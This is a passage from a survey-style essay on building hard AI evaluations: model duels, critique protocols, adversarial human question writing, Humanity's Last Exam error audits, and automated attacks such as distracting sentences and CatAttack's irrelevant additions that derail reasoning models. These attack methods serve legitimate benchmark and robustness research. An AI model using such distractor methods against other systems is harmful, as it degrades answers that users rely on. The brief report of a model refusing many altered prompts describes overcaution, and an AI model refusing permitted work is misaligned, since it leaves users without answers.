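Henniger and Poesia ran three duels for each ordered pair of 18 models, 918 in all, for about $2,400. GPT-5.4 won 60.4% of its rounds as proposer, GPT-5.5 won 38.2%, and no other model won more than 34%. As solvers, those two models solved 98.9% and 97.6% of valid puzzles. Across all models, the opponent solved 55.6% of the proposed puzzles and failed on 16.3%. The remaining 28.2% were invalid because the proposer's own solution didn't work, so models lost points on their own puzzles more often than they won them.

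Many of these failures came from arithmetic errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for whole numbers u and v such that u² − 61v² = 1, with v above 10¹⁷. It got the theory for constructing such numbers right but made a multiplication error. DeepSeek V3.2 asked for a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 754,241 when divided by 1,022,117, and wrongly gave 123,456 as the answer. Exactly one number below 1,022,117 has this property, so the question would have been fair. The rule that questioners must solve their own questions still excluded it, because DeepSeek's answer was wrong.

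The models also differed in how much risk they took. Gemini 3 Flash got its own solution wrong 51.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 2.4% of the time, but its opponents solved 84% of its puzzles. Reducing a model's reasoning effort hurt its puzzle writing far more than its puzzle solving. When GPT-5.5 went from the highest setting to a low one, the share of its puzzles that were invalid rose from 9.7% to 66.4%, while its success rate on other models' puzzles fell only from 97.6% to 89.3%.

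As a result, the overall ranking depends on caution as well as ability. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 69.5% of the valid puzzles it received and won 1.8% of its rounds as proposer, but nearly all its own puzzles were valid. It ranked 11th, three places above the low-effort version of GPT-5.5, which had higher rates of both solving puzzles and winning as proposer. The solving rates are a better guide for someone who only wants to know which model solves harder problems.

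Running the code can't establish whether a puzzle depends on a secret, since a puzzle built on the hash of a random phrase would pass. To test for this, Henniger and Poesia had each proposer attempt its own valid puzzles again without its notes. The proposers solved 90% of them, and counting the opponents' solutions raised the total to 95%. Henniger and Poesia regard the other 5% as consistent with difficulty rather than unsolvability, but the sample solutions had already shown that every valid puzzle was solvable. The 5% may still include puzzles whose solutions a solver could not have found by reasoning.

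The winner, GPT-5.4, has the most doubtful hits. On 99 of its 431 hits (23%), it also failed when it tried the puzzle again, compared with about 7% for GPT-5.5. Even a successful second attempt is not conclusive, since a model that picks a "random" phrase may well think of the same phrase when asked to guess it. If the puzzles often relied on facts peculiar to one company's training data, that company's models should have an advantage, but Henniger and Poesia found none. GPT-5.4 is probably the best puzzle writer of the group by some distance, though 60.4% may overstate how often it exposed a failure of reasoning.

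Some of the questioner's wins had nothing to do with reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 found the intended solution to one puzzle but lost the round because it put the answer between backticks, the marks programmers use to set off code.

Better evidence that the puzzles are hard comes from three models that attempted them after the tournament. They solved 72% of all valid puzzles, but only 34% of those proposed by GPT-5.5 and 23% of those proposed by GPT-5.4, so the difficulty wasn't limited to particular opponents. The puzzles also became harder during a duel, as proposers saw what their opponents could solve. Opponents solved 594 of 918 proposed puzzles in the first round and 490 in the last. Part of that drop came from invalid puzzles, which rose from 207 to 254, but the three later solvers, which saw only valid puzzles, also did worse on those from later rounds.

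The resulting ranking broadly agrees with those from conventional tests. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, its correlation was 0.84 with ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, 0.77 with GPQA Diamond, 0.72 with the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, and 0.69 with Humanity's Last Exam. By Henniger and Poesia's own figures, 10 of the 15 correlations they tested remain significant at the usual threshold after a Bonferroni correction, a strict adjustment for running many tests at once, although they write that all 15 do. The five that don't include the overall ranking's correlation with Humanity's Last Exam. All 15 remain significant under a milder correction. The exact values are uncertain because each comparison covers only 13 to 17 models, but the agreement still makes it unlikely that the winners succeeded mainly through tricks.

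Another way to use code is to ask what a program will output. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025), by Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, language models set such questions for one another. Running the program produces the reference answer, so the questioner can't supply a false one. Gould and colleagues found that questions from weaker models could still distinguish between stronger ones. But a questioner can make these questions hard simply by writing a program that performs thousands of tedious steps, whose output is definite but hardly anyone could work out by hand. A wrong answer to such a question may be due more to the number of steps than to a failure to understand the program.

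### Checking by criticism

Few questions come with a program that can check the answer. A mathematical proof, for example, usually needs a reader who can follow it. Marro and colleagues consider a future in which people can no longer write, answer or mark questions that challenge the best models. Their protocol relies on a specific error often being easier to confirm than the correctness of a whole solution. A judge who could not certify a fifty-page proof may still see that one step divides by zero once somebody points to it.

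The questioner first submits a problem with its own full answer. Every other model then checks both and may claim that the problem is ill-posed, that the answer contains an error, or that the answer is too obscure to check. It must support its claim with specific evidence, such as a counterexample. If the judges uphold any claim, the protocol drops the problem and the questioner may try again. The questioner can therefore benefit from a false reference answer only if it gets past all the other models.

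Once a problem has been accepted, the other models attempt it. A model that gives up loses. If it answers, the questioner must either accept the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or allege a fault. The two may then debate the alleged fault for up to five turns each, after which the models that aren't involved vote on it. Their verdict stands if it is unanimous. Otherwise a person decides, and only has to rule on the alleged fault.

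In one dispute, an answer called a quantity the trace norm of an operator when it was the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. Both measure an operator's size, but if the eigenvalues are 3 and 4, the trace norm is 3 + 4 = 7 and the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A judge can settle the dispute from the two definitions alone, and the answerer conceded the error. Five of the six judges upheld the criticism. GPT-3.5 voted against it while giving reasons that supported it, so under the rules the claim went to a person.

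Marro and colleagues tested the protocol on eight models. Each model had up to five attempts to write a valid question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and together they produced 271 valid questions out of a possible 352. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale succeeded in every area, while GPT-3.5 succeeded in only eight. Seven models answered each valid question, for a total of 1,897 contests, and the questioner won 35% of them.

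Human judges ruled on 61 claims in the main experiment and 125 in earlier trials. The judging took only about 90 hours, or roughly half an hour per claim if that covers both. The judges all had a master's or doctorate in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models.

For the protocol to work on problems beyond human understanding, judges must be able to rule on contestants more capable than themselves. Marro and colleagues used weak models to represent such judges, and report that every model, including GPT-3.5, consistently agreed with the human rulings. Replacing the human judges with each model in turn barely changed the rankings of the answerers, which had correlations of at least 0.976 with the original. But even poor replacements could hardly have altered the order of the eight answerers, because people had ruled on only 44 of the disputed answers,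 about 2% of the contests. The panel or the questioner had settled the rest.

A further test treated the judgments of GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the contestants, as correct. GPT-5.4 judged only 15.7% of GPT-3.5's answers correct, yet agreed with 95.3% of GPT-3.5's critiques. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them. That may be true, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They also report F1 scores, which ignore cases where the critic and GPT-5.4 both reach a negative verdict, and the scores are almost exactly what they would be if there were hardly any such cases. If so, a critic that gave the same verdict every time would have agreed with GPT-5.4 about as often.

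Marro and colleagues accept that an answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. To gauge how many wrong answers survive, they had GPT-5.4 look for pairs of surviving answers to the same question that couldn't both be right. It found 160 contradictory pairs out of 3,779, or 4.23%. Among the four strongest models, only three of 1,570 pairs were contradictory, while the rate for pairs that included GPT-3.5 was 14.5% to 18.3%.

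The results for GPT-3.5 give a rough estimate of how many wrong answers got through. Of its 62 surviving answers that could be compared with GPT-5.2's, nine contradicted them. GPT-5.4 judged about 97% of GPT-5.2's answers correct, so most of those nine were probably errors by GPT-3.5. That would make about one in seven of its surviving answers wrong.

The true share could be higher, because two answers don't contradict each other if they make the same mistake or give faulty proofs of the same true statement. Many of the questions ask for proofs. One of GPT-4o's questions, for example, asks the answerer to prove that the quotient of a Lie group by a discrete normal subgroup is also a Lie group. The near absence of contradictions among the strongest models is encouraging, but it could partly reflect shared blind spots, which GPT-5.4 might have too.

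After a problem has been accepted, only the questioner that wrote it criticizes the other models' answers. If an answer survives this criticism, either the question was easy or the questioner missed an error, and there is no way to tell which from the results. Marro and colleagues therefore give each questioner a single rating that covers both writing hard problems and finding mistakes.

Survival seems good enough for ranking models that are far apart in ability. The answerers' ratings correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three recent mathematics competitions, but the eight models split into a strong group and a weak group that almost any mathematics test would separate. Survival is less reliable evidence that a particular answer is correct, especially if the answer came from a weak model.

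The protocol also has not been tried under the conditions it was designed for. Several of the published sample questions are standard graduate exercises, which a mathematician in the right field could answer and mark without help. On much harder problems, a wrong answer might contain no single fault that a judge could recognize, and models might learn to write errors that are difficult to isolate. Marro and colleagues acknowledge both risks and suggest giving the same questions to stronger critics as they become available, which could expose errors that earlier critics missed.

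## People who write questions against a live model

In the contests between language models described so far, the questioner commits to a question before it sees the reply. Human writers can usually try a draft on the model, read its answer, and change the wording until the model fails.

When people write questions against a live model, researchers call it writing with a model in the loop. Other people then check each question by trying to answer it or reviewing the reference answer. The resulting questions depend on what the writers can see of the model and what the organisers reward.

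### What the writer sees

Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, gave question writers an unusually full view of the model. The writers came from the community around Quizbowl, a quiz in which players hear a paragraph of clues, hardest first, and interrupt as soon as they know the answer. While a writer typed, the screen displayed the model's top five guesses and highlighted the words that had most influenced it. If the top guess was right, the screen also marked where in the question the model first got the answer.

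In one example, a writer drafts a question whose answer is Johannes Brahms, starting with a clue that names Karl Ferdinand Pohl. The model answers correctly at once, and the writer sees that Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article. The writer replaces the name with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein" and adds that Ignaz Pleyel may have composed the theme in question. The model now answers Chopin. Later, the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" lets the model identify Brahms, so the writer gives the title in German.

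A person who knows Brahms's music can still answer the revised question, but it no longer contains the phrases that led the model to him. This kind of rewording was the most common trick, appearing in 38% of a sample of 100 questions. Clues that were new to the models appeared in 26%, and 25% required several steps of reasoning, with some questions falling into more than one category. One clue described the answer as 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae. The models answered "Battle of Thermopylae" instead of 450.

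The type of model also affected the questions. Some writers worked against a search system that matched words with those in past questions, and others worked against a neural network. Questions written against the search system shared fewer names with past questions, and neural networks also got them wrong. Questions written against the neural network had little effect on the search system's accuracy, so some of the weaknesses the writers found were specific to the model they worked against.

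Wallace and colleagues let writers submit questions that had failed to fool the model. Prizes went to questions that the organisers read out at live matches between people and computers, so the reward depended on a question being suitable for a real quiz. The project collected 1,213 questions from 115 writers.

Wallace and colleagues checked whether the questions were fair by mixing sixty of them with sixty from a national high school championship and reading them to experienced players. The players got 89.7% of the new questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance, and they answered the new ones earlier. A neural network that no writer had targeted got 54.1% of ordinary questions right but only 32.4% of the first batch of new ones. The best quiz system of the time had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but it lost 300–30 to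 a comparable team on the new ones. These systems are long obsolete, but the players' results are good evidence that a question can be hard for a model without being obscure or badly written.

### What earns the pay

Paying writers for each question that defeats the model gives them a different incentive. For *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question about it, and highlighted the answer in the text. The model then picked its own answer from the passage. Each task paid $2 and asked for up to five questions that beat the model.

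A program decided whether the worker or the model had won by measuring how much their answers overlapped. It calculated the share of the model's words that appeared in the worker's answer and the share of the worker's words that appeared in the model's answer, then took their harmonic mean, called the F1 score. The model won if the score was above 40%. For example, if the worker highlighted "New York" and the model answered "New York City", the shares were 2/3 and 1, the F1 score was 80%, and the worker had to try again. Without this tolerance, workers could have earned money for trivial differences in where an answer started or ended.

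Bartolo and colleagues repeated the exercise with three models of increasing strength and collected 12,000 questions against each:

| Model in the loop | F1 on ordinary questions | Attempts that beat the model | Average time per task | Kept questions that checkers could answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5% | 59.4% | 9.2 minutes | 88.0% |
| BERT | 90.3% | 47.1% | 12.0 minutes | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | 93.6% | 44.0% | 11.4 minutes | 82.6% |

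At $2 a task, writers with these times earned about $13 an hour against BiDAF and $10 to $10.50 against the two stronger models. When honest work pays less, writers have more reason to repeat a trick that has already worked or to submit a question they doubt. Bartolo and colleagues guarded against this by reviewing a sample of each worker's questions. Anyone whose success rate fell below 80% lost access to the task, and the project discarded all their work.

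The last column of the table comes from an extra check on the questions reserved for testing. Three other people tried to answer each question, and the project kept it if at least one matched the original answer. The whole exercise cost about $27,000, or 75 cents for each of the 36,000 questions.

Questions written against a model shared shorter runs of words with their passages than ordinary questions did. The longest shared run averaged 3.0 words in the standard collection, 2.2 in questions written against BiDAF and 2.0 in those written against RoBERTa. Workers had instructions to avoid words from the passage, which may account for part of the drop. They also asked for fewer dates, names and numbers, and wrote more questions that required comparing or combining facts. People found the questions harder too, and their average F1 score fell from 78.5% on the questions written against BiDAF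 to 73.7% on those written against RoBERTa.

### Dynabench

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public website. The site began with four tasks, including question answering and hate speech detection. Each task ran in rounds, and after one round exposed a model's errors, a stronger model replaced it for the next. By the time of the paper, the question-answering task had 36,406 examples, and human checkers had confirmed a model error on 33.7% of them.

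In the project's task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, some workers wrote sentences from scratch and others edited a sentence from a real review. Those who edited produced more varied language, possibly because people who start from scratch fall back on a few familiar tricks.

Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that writers using their method might concentrate on one weakness while new models lose the ability to handle an earlier one, a cycle like the one in the two-question game. To guard against this, they recommend testing each model on every past round and on good fixed tests, and having writers question several different models. The method is also expensive. An example in a comparable adversarial collection cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 in two ordinary ones, and the cost rises as models become harder to fool.

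Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022), in *Dynatask*, soon added software to the site that let an organiser set up a new task by writing only a short configuration file. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, later took over Dynabench and counted more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 examples. According to MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, its working group on that subject uses the platform to develop benchmarks for datasets, so the site's purpose now extends well beyond fooling models.

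The early question sets quickly became easier for newer models, as Bartolo and colleagues had warned they might. BiDAF scored 5.5% on the questions written against it, while RoBERTa scored 73.2% on them, not far below the human score of 78.5%. Developers could also regain some of the lost accuracy by training new models on the collected questions.

### Why the filter collects faulty questions

Keeping only the questions that a model fails increases the share with wrong reference answers, and this effect grows as models improve. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, and 5% have a wrong reference answer. The models fail all 50 of these, because a correct reply doesn't match the reference answer. They also fail 10% of the other 950, or 95. The organisers therefore keep 145 questions, of which 50, or 34%, have a wrong reference answer.

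In general, if w is the share of submissions with wrong reference answers and e is the models' error rate on sound questions, the faulty share of the kept questions is

w / (w + (1 − w)e).

If 5% of the written questions are faulty (w = 5%), a test made of the questions that models fail is 9.5% faulty when the models fail half of the sound questions, and 72% faulty when they fail only 2% of them. The writers make mistakes at the same rate in both cases, but the second test contains far fewer sound questions.

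The formula assumes that models always fail a question with a wrong reference answer. A model that made the same mistake as the writer would pass, and the filter would remove the question. Shared mistakes should be rare when the answer is a long number or formula, but they may be common when the wrong answer is a popular misconception or one of a few multiple-choice options.

The results of *Beat the AI* fit this explanation well. The share of kept questions that the checkers couldn't answer rose from 12.1% with BiDAF to 14.6% with BERT and 17.4% with RoBERTa. Multiplying each figure by the share of attempts that beat the model gives 7.2, 6.9 and 7.6 unanswerable questions per hundred attempts. Workers apparently wrote unanswerable questions at a nearly constant rate, while fewer of their good questions beat the stronger models. This is only a rough test, because some questions that none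 of the three checkers could answer were probably valid.

A careful review after the filter can remove most of the faulty questions, and it only has to cover those that survive. In the example, if reviewers check the 145 kept questions and catch 90% of the faulty ones, the faulty share falls to 5%. If they catch only half, it is still 21%. The review becomes more difficult as the questions get harder.

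### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the largest test of this kind made from expert questions. Its organisers, at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, screened the questions with models including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). A question with a short written answer could proceed only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could proceed even if one model answered it correctly, since that model might have guessed.

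The $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors could also become co-authors of the paper. They made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models answered incorrectly. Those questions went to expert reviewers, and the final exam has 2,500 questions.

The effect described above could be large at these numbers. If only 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong reference answers and the models failed all of those, 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers (16%) would have been faulty. The actual rate is unknown, partly because many attempts were probably versions of the same question.

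The reviewers therefore had to catch many mistakes, but their instructions did not require them to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes may be enough to judge whether a question at the edge of a specialist's knowledge is clear and interesting, but it is rarely enough to establish that the answer is right. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors and removed questions with serious ones.

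In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using human experts and its own software. It found that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of them (±3.7 percentage points). FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models fail. It also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

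The organisers replied with their own reviews. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the reference answer on 15.4% of the public questions, and on about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25% when they used one reviewer per question, which they consider closer to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how each side settled differences between experts. Even 18% is large for a test that developers use to compare models a few points apart. The organisers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep updating with corrections and new questions.

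Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, produced a more thorough revision. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts examine the wording, answer and explanation of all 2,500 questions, and had leading models attempt each one eight times for comparison. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for the questions that seemed fixable, and a third group chose or combined them to produce 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain because settling them would need rarer expertise, outside references or assumptions that the questions do not state.

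Some of the 1,143 revisions do not affect scores because they changed only the explanation, which markers ignore. The published results suggest that the wording or answer changed in about 26% of text-only questions. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 percentage points on those questions and 9.95 points on all text-only questions, which implies that share if its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same. The results for four other models imply almost exactly the same share. This is higher than the organisers' 15.4%, but it includes questions that needed only notation corrections.

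One of the corrected questions is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft text for it to accept or reject. The question was how often the main model should accept the draft if both models are identical. The original reference answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, because the algorithm accepts every word to which the two models assign the same probability. The new answer is right in theory, but an engineer testing real software could defend the old one. It might have been better to correct the question, which evidently did not specify whether it was about the algorithm or the hardware.

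A physics example is more clear-cut. The question was about the energy that binds an electron to the gap it leaves behind in a very thin material, and the original solution used a negative value for a quantity that must be positive. In the standard two-dimensional model, the binding energy at level n is R/(n − ½)². If this energy is 2 electronvolts at the first level, R is 0.5 electronvolts, and the energy at the third level is 0.5/2.5² = 0.08 electronvolts, which is the corrected answer.

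The corrections raised the scores of all seven models. The highest score, Gemini 3 Pro's, went from 40.4% to 48.2%, and the lowest, Grok 4.1's, went from 19.9% to 29.0%. The ranking stayed the same, except that two tied models moved slightly apart. Some of the increase may be due to the review method. The reviewers compared reference answers with the models' replies, so they were more likely to notice a wrong reference answer that models disagreed with than one that the models also gave.

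Scores rose most in physics and in biology and medicine, and less in chemistry, so the problems that FutureHouse found may lie more in biology than in chemistry. The reviewers judged the answers wrong for 38% of the biology and medicine questions that did not pass the first check unchanged. In engineering and the humanities, they left most such questions undecided.

Models have improved a great deal on the original exam. In the public scores that Henniger and Poesia collected for their 2026 tournament, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45.9%, GPT-5.5 43.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 42.2%. Artificial Analysis reported a score of 68% in October 2026, but that was for a newer model on the refined version of the exam, so the difference is due partly to the questions. If experts dispute 15.4% of the original exam's answers, even a model that made no mistakes might score only about 85% on it.

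### Benchmarks in Leipzig

In the spring of 2026, 49 mathematicians tried a looser filter and a longer review. Most of them met for three days in May at a Max Planck Institute in Leipzig. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting 100 research-level mathematics questions. The contributors were unpaid.

Each question needed a single answer that a solver could not realistically guess, such as a polynomial or a large number. Its difficulty could not come from computation alone, and its solution could not depend on unpublished work. Five leading models attempted each question without web search or code execution, and the question passed if at most three answered correctly. The contributor then wrote a full solution, which in several cases exposed a mistake in the original answer.

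Contributors could read the models' replies, and many revised their questions even after the questions had passed. Some also corrected their own answers. Reading the replies therefore helped contributors find their own errors as well as the models', especially when a model gave a full argument for a different answer.

The looser rule lets in many sound questions that a strict filter would reject, so faulty questions make up a smaller share of the total. It also gives some evidence that the reference answers are right. For 59 of the 100 questions in the final collection, at least one of the five models had produced the reference answer. When an answer is hard to guess, two independent derivations are unlikely to reach the same wrong one.

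Three audits followed. In the first, contributors examined and discussed one another's questions and solutions, which led to corrections, some of them major. Then a language model reviewed every submission and flagged 16 possible mathematical errors. The authors reworded 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and the organisers removed three others. Later test runs led to corrections to four more answers, three of which were changed to match GPT-5.5 Pro's. Finally, the authors rechecked the questions that no model had solved by early June, where undetected mistakes were most likely.

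These errors occurred without prize money, so the incentive that FutureHouse blamed can't be the only cause. Stump and colleagues note that FrontierMath, an expert-written collection run by the research institute Epoch AI, also contained errors. A 2026 review that began with AI assistance found errors in 42% of the collection's 350 problems. Epoch AI revised 135 of them and removed 12.

The models improved so quickly that the Leipzig questions were soon nearly exhausted:

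| Date in 2026 | Models | Attempts per question | Questions solved by the best model | Questions no model had yet solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 22 May | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 2 June | 2 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 28 September | 7, two of them in two modes | 1 | 91 | 1 |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro shared the top score of 91 in September. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 79.

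The rise from 44 to 91 reflects more than mathematical progress, because the September models could search the web and nearly all could run code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions with code at its highest effort setting, but 68 without code at a slightly lower setting. The questions had also been public since June, though their answers had not. Repeated attempts also helped. Four questions went unsolved in September, but weaker models had solved two of them in May, when they had 20 attempts at each.

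Stump and colleagues conclude that exercises based on published research have reached their limit as a test of the best models, though they still separate weaker ones. A strict filter would make the test worse. If the organisers had kept only the questions in the final collection that all the September models failed, four would have remained, and a single undetected mistake would have made a quarter of the test faulty.

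## Programs that search for questions a model gets wrong

A person who writes questions to make a live model fail tries a draft, reads the reply and revises. A program can repeat that loop thousands of times. The three methods in use differ in how much of the question the program may change.

| Method | What goes in | What the program searches | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a question | A question with a known answer | Changes to the text that leave the answer the same | An altered question that the model gets wrong |
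| Searching topics or templates | A set of topics or templates, and a way to make questions and answers from each | The set | Topics or templates with high error rates |
| Training a questioner | A language model and a reward for its questions | The model's internal weights | A model that writes new questions |

The more a program is allowed to change a question, the harder it is to be sure of the right answer. A program that alters an existing question keeps the original answer, but a trained questioner may write new questions that nobody has answered.

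### Adding a distracting sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) modified SQuAD, a Stanford test in which a system reads a Wikipedia paragraph and picks out the answer to a question about it. They added one sentence to the end of the paragraph and left the question and answer unchanged.

One question was "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" The program replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign", so that the new sentence would be about something else. It then added a stock fake answer, "Central Park", to form "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five workers each wrote a version with corrected grammar, and three others removed any that were still ungrammatical or contradicted the right answer. The program tried the remaining versions on the system and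 kept the one that produced the worst reply.

The average F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4% across sixteen published systems. In the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers were phrases from the added sentence.

Such a test is fair only if the right answer has not changed, because otherwise a system loses points for reading the new text correctly. Jia and Liang read 100 of the sentences that had misled one system and found only one doubtful case, where the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". They also gave the altered paragraphs to people, whose score fell from 92.6% to 79.5%. Much of that drop came from counting only the worst of up to five results, which makes ordinary slips more likely to count. With one added sentence chosen at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the sixteen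 systems still lost almost 29.

A second program, which ignored grammar, started with ten random words and kept swapping in whichever word most lowered the system's expected score. The average score of four systems fell to 6.7%, but gibberish chosen for one system was less effective against the others. Words chosen to mislead one system cut its score to 2.7% but left the other three between 25% and 51%.

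Retraining gave little protection once the attack changed. When Jia and Liang trained a system on paragraphs with distracting sentences, its score on the altered test rose from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they then moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the score fell to 39.2%. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and a few stock fake answers.

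### Irrelevant text and reasoning models

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would mislead reasoning models when added to any mathematics problem. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The team's program, CatAttack, saves money by searching against a cheaper model first. GPT-4o proposes an alteration, DeepSeek V3 answers, another model judges the answer, and GPT-4o revises, up to 20 times per problem. CatAttack made DeepSeek V3 fail 574 of the 1,618 problems it had previously solved. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 also appeared to fail 114 of those 574.

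Only about half of the 114 were real errors. CatAttack automatically checks whether an altered problem has changed in meaning, but human reviewers found that 60% of the altered problems meant the same as the originals. R1 answered about 80% of those incorrectly, which leaves roughly 55 real errors.

Rajeev and colleagues then picked three additions that did not depend on the problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" On 225 problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%.

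This tripling is weak evidence. The 4.5% includes every problem answered wrongly with at least one of the three additions, so three harmless sentences could produce the same figure if the usual 1.5% of errors fell on different problems each time. Individually, the advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7 and the suggested number doubled it. The cat fact made no difference to R1, although the paper's abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The counts are also small, since 1.5% of 225 problems is three or four.

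The advice may also have changed the problem. In one example, a woman spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month, and recovers the opening cost in ten months. Her monthly revenue is 25,000/10 + 1,500 = $4,000. When the advice about saving was attached, DeepSeek V3 answered $4,625. That is correct on a strained but not absurd reading, in which she saves 20% of her profit and puts only the rest towards the opening cost, so her revenue is 2,500/0.8 + 1,500 = $4,625.

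*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, August 2026) reports a larger and better-controlled test. Akimitsu took 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and added a passage to each, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. Thirty-eight models attempted every problem five times with the passage and five times without it. Because the study compares averages over all the problems instead of collecting failures, chance errors should affect both conditions equally. With the passages added, accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7, and 37 of the 38 models did worse.

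In *DAGGER* (2026), reasoning models lost a similar amount, 14.2 to 19.9 points, when given Bengali mathematics problems with irrelevant details. Some models without reasoning training lost far more.

| Test | Models | Errors without added text | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatAttack, Rajeev and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | 1.5% | 4.5% (any of three additions) |
| CatAttack, Rajeev and colleagues | Smaller Qwen model trained on R1's output | 2.8% | 8.0% (any of three additions) |
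| Microeconomics, Akimitsu | 17 that reason by default | 33.5% | 44.9% |
| Microeconomics, Akimitsu | 16 that can reason but did not by default | 45.1% | 57.9% |
| Microeconomics, Akimitsu | 5 with no reasoning mode | 55.7% | 69.6% |
| Bengali mathematics, *DAGGER* | Qwen 2.5 (3B), no reasoning mode | 46.3% | 87.0% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, since the three groups lost about the same number of points. But the models that reason by default lost 17% of their correct answers, while those with no reasoning mode lost 31%, so reasoning may help somewhat. The passages lowered accuracy most on problems that models had rated as easy in their original form. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the easiest quarter and 6.1 points on the hardest, partly because models had fewer right answers to lose on the hard problems. The problems are private, so an outsider has to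 request them to confirm that each passage really is irrelevant.

Changes to the form of a text seem to affect the best models less than added irrelevant facts do. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 fixed alterations to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Most of the leading models performed well, although Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Openly released models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. A plausible but irrelevant fact may be harder to handle than a garbled layout because the model has to decide whether to use it. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a small reasoning model gave much more weight to distracting text on the problems it got wrong than on those it got right. This fits the explanation, but the model could also have given the distracting text more weight because it was already failing to solve the problem.

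### Searching topics and templates

Altering questions one at a time shows that a model can fail, but does little to identify the subjects it is weak in. A program can look for those subjects by searching a set of topics. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 as the questioner. GPT-4 proposes topics such as "important events in World War II", and the program drops any outside the set the user has defined as important, for example by Wikipedia page views. GPT-4 then writes questions and answers on each remaining topic using relevant Wikipedia articles. For mathematics, it writes code that computes the answer. The tested model gets neither the articles nor the code. GPT-4 then sees the model's accuracy on every topic so far, for example 90% on the Second World War and 70% on the history of science, and uses it to propose harder topics.

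The program selects the topics that maximize

novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separation,

where β₁ and β₂ are weights. Difficulty is the error rate of the best model tested. Separation is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. Novelty is high if the topic ranks the models differently from what existing tests would predict.

The best models' accuracy was 22% lower on the resulting questions than on benchmarks written by people. The questions also exposed some odd gaps, such as Google's Gemini Pro doing well on existing history tests but worse than some much smaller models on Fordism and the Permian extinction. These models are now obsolete, so the search method is more interesting than the scores.

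GPT-4's reference answers are more reliable when it works from a document, but the formula still favours topics where those answers are wrong. Suppose two models score 80% and 60% on a topic, so that difficulty is 20 points and separation is 10. If a fifth of the reference answers are wrong and neither model matches the wrong ones, the scores become 64% and 48%. Difficulty then rises to 36 points, while separation falls only to 8.

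A topic can also look hard because of a few unlucky answers. *QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) addresses this by searching templates. A template sets the kind of problem, and a program fills in new names and numbers each time, so the search can test the same weakness as often as necessary.

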